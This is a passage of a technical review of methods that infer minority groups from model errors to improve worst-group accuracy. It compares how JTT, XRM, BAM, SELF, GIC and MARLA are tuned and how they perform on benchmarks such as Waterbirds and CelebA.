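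Label correction failed when the wrong labels were concentrated in the minority groups. As the share of wrong labels in those groups rose from 10% to 60%, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. POTER still reached 78.3% at the 60% level. At that level, most of a minority image's nearest neighbours also have wrong labels, which makes them unreliable for correcting its label.

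Mislabelling within the minority groups would hide the examples the method is meant to find, whereas random mistakes mainly add false alarms. A waterbird on land recorded as a landbird appears to follow the shortcut, so the reference model's prediction matches the label and the image isn't flagged. If 60% of the 500 minority examples in the earlier calculation had wrong labels and all other labels were correct, the error set would contain only about 202 of them, compared with 490 when every label was right.

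POTER's results depend on group labels, which error-based methods try to avoid. The Waterbirds validation set contains 599 minority images, more than twice the 240 in the training set. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that POTER needs a representative validation set and that handling groups missing from it remains an open problem.

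## Can the flagging be tuned without any group labels?

POTER uses group labels openly. A method that "needs no group labels" usually needs none on the training data but still uses them for tuning. Liu and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels to choose JTT's stopping time, learning rate, penalty on large parameters, and the number of times it repeats a flagged example. This kind of tuning requires someone to have already identified the spurious attribute and recorded it for a thousand or more examples.

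### Tuning for average accuracy

The simplest alternative is to choose the settings that give the best average accuracy on the validation set. Liu and colleagues tried this with three methods. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
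| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Without the validation labels, all three methods do worse than standard training tuned for the worst group, which reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA.

Average accuracy is a poor guide for tuning because it usually falls when the worst group improves. On CelebA, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by 34 points over standard training but lowered average accuracy from 95.6% to 88.0%, so anyone choosing by average accuracy would reject it. Liu and colleagues also found that tuning for average accuracy typically led to a weaker penalty on large parameters and more epochs of training. Both make it easier for a reference model to memorize minority examples, and someone tuning for average accuracy has little reason to stop within JTT's narrow window of 40 to 60 epochs on Waterbirds.

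### How few validation labels are enough?

Liu and colleagues also tuned JTT on smaller validation sets. The counts of minority images below are estimates that assume random sampling.

| Share of validation set | Waterbirds on land | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds | Blond men | Worst-group accuracy, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 133 | 86.7% | 182 | 81.1% |
| 1/5 | 27 | 84.0% | 36 | 81.1% |
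| 1/10 | 13 | 86.9% | 18 | 81.1% |
| 1/20 | 7 | 76.0% | 9 | 82.2% |

The caption in the JTT paper says the drop at one twentieth of the validation set occurs on CelebA, but the reported numbers show it on Waterbirds. With only seven waterbirds on land, a single image changes the group's measured accuracy by 14 points, so a bad setting can easily look best. CelebA had only about nine blond men at that size, yet its accuracy did not drop. The three identical results of 81.1% suggest that one JTT setting was clearly better than the others on CelebA, so even a small sample could identify it.

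SELF, which finetunes the last layer on a few high-scoring held-out examples, seems to need even fewer labels. LaBonte and colleagues tuned its early-stop disagreement version with only 1% of the group labels, which left 6 images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA, and found that SELF was robust to this reduction.

Six images give very little information about the worst group. A random draw of six from the Waterbirds validation set contains no waterbird on land about half the time, and 99 random images from CelebA contain fewer than one blond man on average. SELF can hardly have used these labels to measure worst-group accuracy. More likely, most of the 27 combinations of settings in its search perform similarly, so a nearly random choice does little harm, which is not the case for JTT.

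### Counting changed labels

XRM trains twin networks that replace training labels with each other's confident mistakes. To tune it, Pezeshki and colleagues train the twins with ten combinations of settings and keep the pair with the most labels that differ from the originals at the end of training. A label that changes several times therefore counts at most once, and one that changes back does not count.

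Each changed label belongs to an example that a twin confidently misclassified without having trained on it. If these mistakes come from the shortcut, more changed labels mean the twins rely on it more, as a reference model should.

However, mistakes can have other causes. On Waterbirds, twins that followed the background perfectly would change the labels of the 240 minority images, or 5% of the training set. Twins that called every bird a landbird would change all 1,113 waterbird labels, or 23%, and so be selected over the twins that followed the background. Pezeshki and colleagues exclude settings that misclassify every example in a class, and they weight the classes equally during training, which makes this outcome less likely. But twins that misclassified half of the waterbirds would pass the exclusion rule and still change more labels than twins that followed the background perfectly.

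The direct evidence for the rule comes from Waterbirds. Pezeshki and colleagues varied the twins' learning rate and their penalty on large parameters, then trained group DRO, with its own settings fixed, on each resulting set of inferred groups. The twins with the most changed labels led to a worst-group accuracy of 87.3%, about the same as with the true groups. Many other combinations did almost as well, so the experiment is stronger evidence that XRM tolerates a range of settings than that the count of changed labels can find the best one.

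### Flagged validation examples as stand-ins for a group

XRM uses the count only to select the twins. Group DRO, which trains on the inferred groups, has its own settings. To choose them, XRM also infers groups in the validation set and uses the lowest accuracy among these groups in place of true worst-group accuracy.

How well this works depends on what fraction of the flagged validation examples are minority examples. In the earlier Bayes calculation, minority examples made up 72% of the errors when the shortcut held in 95% of the data. They would make up 98% if it held in only half, as in the Waterbirds validation set. Good results on Waterbirds therefore overstate how well the substitute works with an ordinary validation set.

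Wrong labels also limit the score. With 5% of labels wrong at random, 42% of the flagged examples in that calculation were mislabelled majority examples. Even a classifier that always recognized the true class would score only about 58% on the flagged set, because its correct answers on the mislabelled examples would count as mistakes. It would still score higher than a classifier that followed the shortcut, but differences between good classifiers would be harder to see.

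One comparison by Pezeshki and colleagues isolates how well a substitute for true group labels works for choosing settings. Standard training doesn't use groups, so they can affect it only through that choice. The table shows the worst-group test accuracy of standard training when the team chose the settings that maximized the lowest accuracy across classes, across XRM groups or across true groups. MetaShift is another image benchmark with two classes.

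| Validation groups | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes only | 66.4% | 54.3% | 67.9% | 67.2% | 64.2% |
| XRM's groups | 66.4% | 58.6% | 69.1% | 64.7% | 71.7% |
| True groups | 66.4% | 55.1% | 72.0% | 74.0% | 69.8% |

As a tuning criterion for standard training, XRM's inferred groups did clearly better than class labels on MetaShift and slightly better on CelebA and MultiNLI. On CivilComments they did worse than class labels and nine points worse than the true groups, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points over ten runs. The choice of criterion made no difference on Waterbirds. Overall, the inferred groups are only a modest improvement on class labels, which are already available.

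### The pseudo worst group of a classification tree

The neural classification trees of Garg and colleagues also assign every validation image to an easy or a hard node. The method measures the accuracy in each predicted node and takes the lowest value as its *pseudo worst-group accuracy*. It uses the nodes from the first split even if the tree has split further, since deeper nodes may contain too few images for a reliable estimate.

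This score decides when to stop splitting. If $s^\star$ is the best score so far and $n$ the number of images in the worst pseudo-group, another round is acceptable only if its score is at least

$$s^\star-1.96\sqrt{\frac{s^\star(1-s^\star)}{n}}.$$

For example, if the best score is 0.82 and the worst pseudo-group has 100 images, the next round must reach about 0.74. Garg and colleagues also use the score to choose learning rates and other settings, and to decide which epoch's model to keep.

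Unlike accuracy on the true groups, accuracy on a large pseudo-group can be high even when accuracy on a minority group within it is low. A node determines the predicted class, so every image in a pseudo-group has the same prediction, and the pseudo-group's accuracy is the share of its images that belong to that class. Suppose the easy landbird node receives all 467 landbirds on land in the Waterbirds validation set and half of the 133 waterbirds on land. Its accuracy is about 88%, although the tree gets only half of the waterbirds on land right.

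In practice, the score still ranked models well on most datasets. Garg and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the score and true worst-group accuracy during training, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was 0.92 on CelebA, 0.90 on colored digits, 0.87 on Waterbirds and 0.71 on skin lesions. CelebA is the most convincing case, because its validation set is as skewed as its training set. In four of five CelebA runs, the rule chose the tree with a single split, which also had the higher true worst-group accuracy.

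The correlation was only 0.43 on the digits with very few 8s, where the first split had put many of the 8s in the easy node. The flags and the tuning score come from the same split, so the score can't be used to detect a group that the split missed.

### Differences in accuracy between classes

Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, propose a criterion that does not depend on the flags at all. Their method, BAM, gives each training example its own adjustable vector $b_i$ and trains the reference model with the loss

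$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i)+\lambda b_i,\;y_i\big).$$

The network $f_\theta$ fits easy examples by itself, but when it is slow to fit an example, the vector $b_i$ can supply the right label instead, which leaves the network little training signal from that example. After this stage, BAM discards the vectors, flags the network's errors, and continues training the same network with the flagged examples repeated, whereas JTT trains a new one.

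To decide when to stop, BAM uses the average difference in validation accuracy between pairs of classes. For $C$ classes with accuracies $A_1,\dots,A_C$, this is

$$\text{ClassDiff}=\frac{1}{\binom{C}{2}}\sum_{i<j}|A_i-A_j|.$$

With two classes, ClassDiff is the gap between their accuracies, and the setting with the lowest ClassDiff is selected. Li and colleagues prove that if no two groups differ in accuracy by more than $\epsilon$, then ClassDiff is at most $\epsilon$. This follows because a class's accuracy is a weighted average of its groups' accuracies.

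The converse is false, because ClassDiff can be small even when accuracy differs widely between groups. On Waterbirds, the standard model of Liu and colleagues had accuracies of 99.3% and 73.3% on the two landbird groups and 96.3% and 72.6% on the two waterbird groups. If the groups within each class are the same size, class accuracy is 86.3% for landbirds and 84.5% for waterbirds. ClassDiff is then less than two points, although the best and worst groups are 27 points apart, because the shortcut harms both classes about equally. On CelebA, where the shortcut mainly harms one class, the same calculation gives a gap of about 11 points. But blond men make up only 6% of the blond people in the validation set, so their accuracy has little direct effect on the gap.

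Li and colleagues nevertheless found that lower ClassDiff went with higher worst-group accuracy on all their datasets, including versions with different sizes and degrees of imbalance, unless ClassDiff fluctuated around one value. This may be because ClassDiff is used only to choose among networks that BAM has already trained on repeated errors. If too much repetition makes a network favor one class, ClassDiff will rise. The Waterbirds calculation suggests that ClassDiff would be much less reliable for deciding whether a model needs such training at all. Li and colleagues also tested no dataset with more than three classes.

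### Checking the flags before training

These criteria all reduce the need for labels, but Joshi and colleagues, who trained more than 5,000 models for their benchmark study, were more concerned with reducing computation. They found that the worst settings within the usual ranges achieved at most 30% of the best settings' worst-group accuracy. On UrbanCars, careful tuning improved on earlier published results by 23% on average.

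Such tuning takes a lot of compute when a method first infers groups and then trains on them, because each way of inferring the groups needs its own set of training runs. With ten settings for each stage, a full search trains 100 final models. A researcher who could pick the best inferred groups first would need to train only ten. Joshi and colleagues estimate that inferring groups makes tuning take about 100 times as much compute, and that checking the groups directly would remove this increase.

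The check measures how accurately the inference classifies validation examples as majority or minority. This accuracy correlated strongly with final worst-group accuracy on three datasets, though somewhat less for SPARE, which clusters early outputs, than for the other methods. The check reduces the compute needed for tuning, but it still requires a validation set with group labels.

Plain accuracy is also a risky measure for this purpose. At least two of the three datasets have validation sets with equally large groups, but if only 5% of the examples were in the minority, a method that flagged nothing would be 95% accurate. Measuring precision and recall would reveal that failure.

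### Results with and without validation groups

Pezeshki and colleagues collected worst-group accuracies for methods tuned with and without group labels on the validation set. They include AFR only among the methods tuned with those labels. Learning to Split searches for a way to divide the data so that a model trained on one part fails on the other.

| Method | Validation groups | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
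|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | yes | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 69.5% | 64.3% |
| | no | 66.4% | 54.3% | 67.9% | 67.2% | 63.9% |
| Learning from Failure | yes | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 50.3% | 68.9% |
| | no | 75.0% | 53.0% | 57.3% | 42.2% | 56.9% |
| EIIL | yes | 78.7% | 77.8% | 70.0% | 67.0% | 73.4% |
| | no | 64.5% | 41.7% | 64.7% | – | – |
| JTT | yes | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 64.3% | 76.2% |
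| | no | 71.2% | 48.3% | 65.1% | 51.0% | 58.9% |
| AFR | yes | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% | 78.6% |
| Learning to Split | no | 86.1% | 83.3% | 72.1% | – | – |
| BAM | no | 89.1% | 80.1% | 70.8% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| XRM with group DRO | no | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% | 80.4% |
| Group DRO, true groups | yes | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 80.5% |

When the validation set has no group labels, JTT loses 17 points on average and falls below standard training, as does Learning from Failure. BAM and XRM, which have their own criteria for tuning without group labels, do about as well as group DRO with the true groups.

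Small differences in this table mean little. Pezeshki and colleagues themselves ran XRM, group DRO and standard training without validation groups, but took the remaining figures from earlier papers. The table has no CivilComments result for EIIL without validation groups or for Learning to Split. The CivilComments column also seems to mix different setups, since the JTT paper reports 69.3% for JTT and 57.4% for standard training. The table's JTT results without validation groups are higher than the 62.5% and 40.6% that the JTT paper reports when tuning for average accuracy, so the source of those results probably used another criterion.

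The text of the XRM paper names JTT as the second-best method without group labels, but in the table BAM scores far higher than JTT and less than a point below XRM. BAM leads on Waterbirds and CivilComments, and XRM on CelebA and MultiNLI.

A method with nothing to tune is a useful baseline. LaBonte and colleagues trained a network on 95% of the training data and refitted its last layer on the other 5%, sampling the classes equally both times and keeping all settings fixed. Worst-group accuracy was 72.4% on Waterbirds and 74.1% on CelebA, well above that of JTT tuned for average accuracy. Compared with class-balanced standard training, it rose 8 points on CelebA and 20 on CivilComments, did not improve on Waterbirds, and fell 3 points on MultiNLI. The fixed settings came from earlier work on the same benchmarks, so they may indirectly reflect some knowledge of the groups.

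### Why not train on the labelled examples?

Pezeshki and colleagues object that a validation set with group labels defeats the purpose of inferring groups, because those labels could be used to refit the last layer directly. This objection is hard to answer for full validation sets, because DFR uses the labels to refit the last layer and beat JTT, which used them only for tuning, by six points on Waterbirds and seven on CelebA.

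Inferring groups is easier to justify when labels are scarce. LaBonte and colleagues compared DFR and SELF with equal but progressively smaller numbers of group labels, which DFR used for retraining and SELF for tuning. SELF lost less performance when very few labels remained. DFR needs examples from every group, and six images may not include all four Waterbirds groups. JTT also still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with about 120 labelled validation images.

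Minority examples can also take a lot of labeling to find. About 0.9% of the CelebA validation images show blond men, so collecting 90 of them means checking the gender of about 10,000 randomly chosen people. If hair color is already recorded, an annotator could check only the blond people, but would still have to check about 1,500 images.

Group labels can also describe the wrong groups. Pezeshki and colleagues tested XRM on colored digits from two labelled environments, in which color matched the class 80% and 90% of the time. Shape matched the class 75% of the time in both. A model that used only the color shortcut would score at least 80% in each environment, so even its worst-environment accuracy would be higher than that of a model that used only shape. In the test data, color matched the class only 10% of the time. Group DRO's test accuracy was 10.1% with the labelled environments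 and 69.7% with XRM's inferred groups.

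## Does a more accurate flagged set raise worst-group accuracy?

With the same training procedure, a more accurate flagged set usually gives higher worst-group accuracy. The gain is often only a few points, and in some experiments a less accurate set, or even a random one, does just as well. The result depends largely on how the flags change the balance between classes and how the second round of training uses them.

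### Better groups with the same training method

Han and Zou inferred groups in three ways: from a standard model's errors, with EIIL's search, and with GIC, their classifier for the spurious attribute. They then tried each set of groups with four training methods. Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest, upsampling repeats minority examples as JTT does, and mixup trains on blends of two examples. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

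| Training method | Waterbirds, errors | EIIL | GIC | CelebA, errors | EIIL | GIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 75.6% | 77.2% | 80.2% | 77.2% | 81.7% | 82.1% |
| Subsampling | 79.4% | 81.9% | 83.5% | 78.5% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| Upsampling | 83.8% | 81.3% | 84.1% | 81.5% | 84.8% | 87.2% |
| Mixup | 82.1% | 85.7% | 86.3% | 80.6% | 84.9% | 89.4% |

GIC's groups, which had the highest recall, gave the highest worst-group accuracy in all eight comparisons. They beat groups based on model errors by an average of 3.3 points on Waterbirds and 6.8 on CelebA. But the training method mattered about as much. With GIC's groups, worst-group accuracy ranged from 80.2% to 86.3% on Waterbirds and from 82.1% to 89.4% on CelebA, depending on the method.

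All these results use a ResNet-50, and GIC's final models stopped training at the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on group-labelled validation data. Without this early stopping, GIC lost 2 to 6 points, about as much as it had gained by using its own groups instead of groups from errors. The methods were also not all tuned the same way. The figures for errors with upsampling and for EIIL with group DRO match the paper's JTT and EIIL baselines, including their standard deviations, so they probably come from those methods' own settings.

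Zhu and colleagues also changed only the flagging when they tested removing class information from CLIP's features. Worst-group accuracy rose only slightly on Waterbirds, but it rose 21 points on CelebA, which is among the largest gains that a more accurate flagged set alone has produced.

Their final classifier learns to predict inferred groups instead of classes. If $h_g(x)$ is its score for group $g$ and $\beta_g$ that group's share of the training data, the loss is

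$$-\ln\frac{\exp\big(h_g(x)+\tau\ln\beta_g\big)}{\sum_{g'}\exp\big(h_{g'}(x)+\tau\ln\beta_{g'}\big)}.$$

The added term, whose strength is $\tau$, favors common groups during training, so the scores don't have to. After training, the method drops this term and adds up the scores of the groups in each class. It doesn't require choosing how many times to repeat a flagged example.

This rule can depart from the optimum for the average error over groups even when the groups are perfect, although Zhu and colleagues present it as optimal. The optimum adds the groups' likelihoods, whereas adding scores amounts to multiplying them. For example, an image might have likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.01 under the two waterbird groups, and 0.3 and 0.05 under the two landbird groups. The sum is larger for "waterbird" (0.91 versus 0.35), but the product is larger for "landbird" (0.015 versus 0.009).

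### What false alarms and missed examples cost

Kumar compared standard training, training with the blur test's flags and training with the true groups. All three used the same network, starting parameters, optimizer and number of epochs. Kumar argues that the flagged set's low precision matters little, because giving extra weight to a majority image does much less harm than failing to give it to a minority image.

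On Waterbirds, the accuracies of the separate groups suggest that false alarms do matter:

| Group | Standard training | Blur test's flags | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| landbird, land | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| landbird, water | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| waterbird, land | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| waterbird, water | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

The blur test flagged about 70% of each minority group. Yet waterbirds on land got 82% of the improvement they got from using the true groups, while landbirds on water got only 27%. The flagged landbirds also included a higher share of false alarms. Only 34% of them were on water, while about 51% of the flagged waterbirds were on land.

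Kumar's training samples equally often from the flagged and unflagged parts of each class. If $P$ is the minority share of the flagged part and $m$ the minority share of the unflagged part, minority images make up

$$\frac{P+m}{2}$$

of the images drawn from that class. Here $m$ is 1.6% in both classes, so the minority share is 26% for waterbirds and 18% for landbirds, compared with 50% for the true groups. If the blur test had missed the same images but raised no false alarms, the share would have been about 51% in both classes. Under this sampling rule, precision therefore determines how often the model sees minority images, and recall determines how many different ones it sees. Low recall still has a cost, because a network can memorize a few images that it sees repeatedly. Kumar ran each setting only once, so the difference between the two groups could partly be chance.

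Methods that fix the weights in advance are exposed to false alarms in a similar way. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, propose BISE, which leaves a trained network's parameters unchanged and learns which neurons to remove. Its loss gives each example a weight of

$$\frac{1}{C\rho}\;\text{ if it follows the shortcut,}\qquad \frac{C-1}{C(1-\rho)}\;\text{ if it breaks it,}$$

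where $C$ is the number of classes and $\rho$ the share of examples that follow the shortcut. With two classes and $\rho=0.95$, the weights are 0.53 and 10.

Suppose an error-based method supplied the flags for 10,000 examples. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the 9,500 majority examples, those 475 would have a total weight of 4,750, nearly as much as all 500 minority examples. A missed minority example would lose 9.5 of its weight of 10, so one miss matters as much as one wrong flag. Wrong flags are the larger danger because there are many more majority examples to flag by mistake. BISE also penalizes information about the spurious attribute in the network's features, and wrong flags could misdirect that penalty too.

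### When false alarms help JTT

Flagging majority-group examples can also help worst-group accuracy. More than half of JTT's reconstructed error set on Waterbirds consists of waterbirds on water, a majority group. When Liu and colleagues removed them, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%.

The removal should have improved the set by the usual measures. It raised precision from 19% to 40% for waterbirds on land, and from 46% to 97% for both minority groups together, without changing recall. Liu and colleagues say these images matter because the classes are imbalanced, and flagging the images makes the rarer class more common.

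The table is a rough check based on the reconstructed counts. It shows the mix of groups if JTT repeats each flagged image 50 times, as Garg and colleagues did.

| Group | Training data | With full error set | Without waterbirds on water in the error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| landbird, land | 73% | 21% | 34% |
| landbird, water | 4% | 20% | 33% |
| waterbird, land | 1% | 14% | 23% |
| waterbird, water | 22% | 44% | 10% |

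Removing the waterbirds on water reduces the share of waterbirds from 59% to 33%. It also makes waterbirds on water the smallest group and reverses the shortcut, since 30% of waterbirds are then on water, compared with 49% of landbirds. A model could lose accuracy by treating water as a sign of a landbird. Liu and colleagues report only the lowest group accuracy, so it is not clear which group lost accuracy. Repeating the remaining images fewer times might have recovered some of the loss.

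In a second test, the team replaced every flagged image with a random one from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, to 86%. They conclude that the mix of groups matters but the particular images do not seem to. For waterbirds on land, the test could hardly have shown that the particular images matter, because JTT had flagged 49 of the 56, and any 49 distinct images from that group include at least 42 of the original ones. The result is more informative about landbirds on water and waterbirds on water, where most of the images could change.

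### Random selection and class balance

SELF provides a harder test, because LaBonte and colleagues compared its four scores for choosing held-out examples with random selection. They used the same networks and training procedure for all five versions and tuned them on validation data with group labels. The table shows the worst-group share of the selected examples and the final worst-group accuracy. For random selection, the share is the expected value.

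| How SELF chose the examples | CelebA, share | Accuracy | CivilComments, share | Accuracy | MultiNLI, share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1% | 80.2% | 7% | 80.5% | 2% | 65.0% |
| Misclassification | 25% | 83.0% | 51% | 62.7% | 4% | 72.2% |
| Early-stop misclassification | 7% | 80.4% | 37% | 65.8% | 20% | 73.3% |
| Dropout disagreement | 13% | 85.7% | 13% | 69.9% | 3% | 68.7% |
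| Early-stop disagreement | 2% | 83.9% | 24% | 79.1% | 4% | 70.7% |

On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy rises with the worst-group share of the flagged set. On CelebA, the relation is weak, and early-stop disagreement gave higher accuracy than misclassification even though its flagged set had a much smaller worst-group share. On CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy falls during standard training, the relation is nearly reversed, and random selection gave the highest accuracy. On Waterbirds, all five results lie between 91.1% and 93.0%. Random selection is less reliable. Its standard deviation on CelebA was 6.4 points over three runs, so its average there may be high by chance.

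Random selection can work because SELF samples the classes equally often when it finetunes the last layer. LaBonte and colleagues measured the effect of class balance separately by retraining the last layer on the whole held-out set, with no selection at all:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Average share of DFR's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, classes balanced | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% | 85% |
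| Last-layer retraining, unbalanced | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% | 76% |
| Last-layer retraining, classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% | 94% |
| DFR, groups balanced | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% | 100% |

The paper's summary figure of 94% overstates how close class-balanced retraining comes to DFR, because class-balanced standard training already reaches 85% by the same measure. Class-balanced retraining is 13 points behind DFR on CelebA, and on MultiNLI it is worse than not retraining. Its Waterbirds result is partly due to the held-out set's balanced backgrounds. The best evidence that class balance can replace group labels comes from CivilComments, where the held-out set has roughly the same skew as the training data.

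Another experiment helps explain why rough selections can do well. The team started with a group-balanced held-out set and gradually replaced worst-group examples with others from the same class. On CelebA, they went from 92 blond men and 92 blond women to 23 and 161, leaving the non-blond images unchanged. On average over the four datasets, the first quarter of the worst-group examples gave 67% of the total improvement over standard training. So a flagged set may give much of the benefit while it is still far from balanced, and making it more accurate then adds less.

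### When inferred groups match the true ones

With mixup, GIC's groups give nearly the same worst-group accuracy as true groups. Han and Zou compared mixup on GIC's groups with LISA, which applies the same mixup to true groups, and used LISA's training settings. Worst-group accuracy was 89.4% with GIC's groups and 89.3% with true groups on CelebA, and 72.5% and 72.6% on CivilComments. It was lower with GIC's groups on Waterbirds (86.3% versus 89.2%) and on colored digits (72.2% versus 73.3%). With group DRO, the gaps were larger, about 10 points on Waterbirds and 5 on CelebA.

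Han and Zou attribute the difference to semantic consistency, GIC's tendency to group people by appearance. This harms methods that sample by group, because short-haired blond women then crowd the group meant for blond men. But it may help mixup, which has a step that blends two blond people from different gender groups to weaken the link between gender and hair color. On CelebA, this step pastes a patch of one photograph into the other. If the groups come from the true labels, the man may have long hair, and blending him with a woman still shows long blond hair. If they come from GIC, the "male" example may be a short-haired woman, and the blend looks more like a blond man.

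The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it consists mainly of example pictures. The advantage on CelebA is 0.1 points, while LISA's results there have a standard deviation of 1.1. A better test would assign wrong gender labels at random to the same number of people. If mixup did as well with those labels, semantic consistency would not be needed to explain the result, and mixup might work despite wrong groups.

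Pezeshki and colleagues also found that group DRO reaches about the same worst-group accuracy with XRM's groups as with human-labeled ones. They ran both versions ten times with the same training algorithm, but chose settings for one using XRM's validation groups and for the other using human-labeled validation groups.

The match, measured over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, depends on group DRO:

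| Training method | Waterbirds, human groups | Waterbirds, XRM | Four-benchmark average, human groups | Four-benchmark average, XRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 86.5% | 88.1% | 80.5% | 80.4% |
| Reweighting by group size | 87.3% | 82.0% | 78.7% | 76.4% |
| Subsampling | 87.1% | 77.7% | 73.6% | 68.9% |

Group DRO may be less affected by contaminated groups because it weights groups by loss. If an inferred group contains many easy majority examples, its loss falls and so does its weight, whereas a method that weights groups by size keeps emphasizing it. But this can't be a general rule, since group DRO gave the lowest accuracy of the four training methods with GIC's groups.

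True groups can also give lower worst-group accuracy than inferred ones. On MultiNLI, subsampling reached 52.4% with human-labeled groups and 72.0% with the groups XRM inferred. The smallest human-labeled group has 1,521 sentence pairs, so balancing all six groups leaves only 9,126 pairs, or 4% of the data. XRM's smallest group was probably larger, so subsampling would have discarded less data. On CivilComments, the human-labeled groups did better, with 71.1% against 44.6% for XRM's.

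### Why XRM beats human groups on colored digits

The largest gap between XRM and human labels is on ColorMNIST, the colored digits from the end of the previous section. Group DRO reached 69.7% with XRM's groups and 10.1% with the human ones. The human labels record only which of two environments an image came from, while XRM separates the digits whose color matches their class from those whose color does not. Pezeshki and colleagues report that XRM makes this split perfectly. The table gives the expected training accuracy of two simple rules under each grouping.

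| Grouping | Group | Rule based on color | Rule based on shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | first environment | 80% | 75% |
| | second environment | 90% | 75% |
| XRM | color matches | 100% | 75% |
| | color does not match | 0% | 75% |

The color rule has a better worst case than the shape rule with the human environments, but the shape rule is clearly better with XRM's groups, because the color rule fails completely on one of them. A perfect shape rule would reach 75% on the test data, so XRM's result is close to the maximum.

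XRM's flags would score poorly against the human environments. If the two environments are the same size, the flagged images include 20% of the first and 10% of the second. As predictions of which images belong to the first environment, the flags have 67% precision and 20% recall. They help because they identify the images where the shortcut fails, which the human labels do not. This dataset also accounts for XRM's whole advantage over human groups across the paper's seven benchmarks, where XRM averages 78.1% and human groups average 70.1%. Without this dataset, the averages are 79.5% for XRM and 80.1% for human groups.

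XRM also did about as well as human labels on five image collections whose environments are different sources, such as photographs and sketches. Pezeshki and colleagues trained with CORAL, a method that makes the features from different environments statistically similar. Accuracy on the worst test environment averaged 49.4% with XRM's environments, 49.3% with the human ones and 46.7% with standard training. XRM was behind on the largest collection, DomainNet, at 11.6% compared with 13.3%.

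### Using errors to correct a few directions

A newer method shows how much can change when the error signal stays the same and only the training differs. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, keep a trained network fixed and correct its outputs using a held-out fifth of the training data. Their method, MARLA, has no flagged set. It gives each held-out example a weight

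$$\mu_i\propto e^{\gamma(1-p_i)},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the network gives to the recorded label. With $\gamma=4$, an example with $p=0.1$ has 30 times the weight of one with $p=0.95$.

MARLA then finds the $k$ directions in which the weighted features vary most. If these directions are the columns of a matrix $V_k$ and $z$ is the feature vector of an input, the corrected class scores are

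$$f(x)+A^\top V_k^\top z.$$

Training changes only $A$, which has one number for each direction and class. So the correction can use features that vary among poorly predicted examples, but it cannot change the last layer in any other direction.

To test this restriction, Gourabathina and colleagues compared MARLA with a version that retrains the entire last layer. MARLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 82.0% for the unrestricted version, and 75.3% compared with 56.4% on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Both differences were larger than the one GIC's better groups had made on Waterbirds. The error signal was still necessary, because directions chosen without the error weights gave no improvement at any $k$ in a test on artificial data.

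MARLA's settings can be chosen by the lowest accuracy across classes, which needs no group labels. Choosing them by worst-group accuracy instead raised worst-group accuracy from 90.1% to 90.7% on Waterbirds, from 82.8% to 85.0% on CelebA and from 71.6% to 72.9% on CivilComments, and made almost no difference on MultiNLI.

The paper's comparison with older methods is less even. Gourabathina and colleagues report that SELF, tuned without group labels, reached only 77.4% on Waterbirds and 20.9% on MultiNLI, far below what LaBonte and colleagues reported. LaBonte and colleagues finetuned on half the validation set, whereas Gourabathina and colleagues set aside part of the training data, which on Waterbirds is much more skewed than the validation set. The JTT figures are marked as coming from the team's own implementation, but on four benchmarks they match those in the XRM paper to the last digit,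 so they probably come from an earlier study.

In the same comparison, emphasizing errors sharply lowered worst-group accuracy on GRACE, a registry of heart patients. Standard training was already 93.3% accurate on the worst group, but JTT reached only 67.2% and SELF 46.7%. MARLA reached 94.2%, a gain over standard training smaller than its standard deviation of 1.6 points.

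## When can errors and disagreement not reveal the worst group?

XRM came close to the best possible result on colored digits, where color was the shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues also tested it on three other versions of that dataset, including two where a model should rely on color. The four versions form two pairs with identical training images and labels but different worst groups, so no method that uses only images and labels can identify the worst group in all four.

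### Identical training data, different worst groups

Every version has two features, the digit's shape and its color. The core feature matches the label equally often in both training environments. The spurious feature matches the label at different rates in the two environments, and in only 10% of the test data.

| Core feature | Shape matches label | Color matches label | Standard training | XRM with group DRO | Core feature alone |
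|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| color | 75% | 85% | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| color | 85% | 75% | 75% | 40% | 75% |

The first row is the version from earlier sections, where color matches the label in 80% of images in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second row, shape matches the label in 80% and 70%. Pooling the environments removes this difference, and of every 10,000 images, each version has 6,375 where both features match the label, 2,125 where only color does, 1,125 where only shape does, and 375 where neither does.

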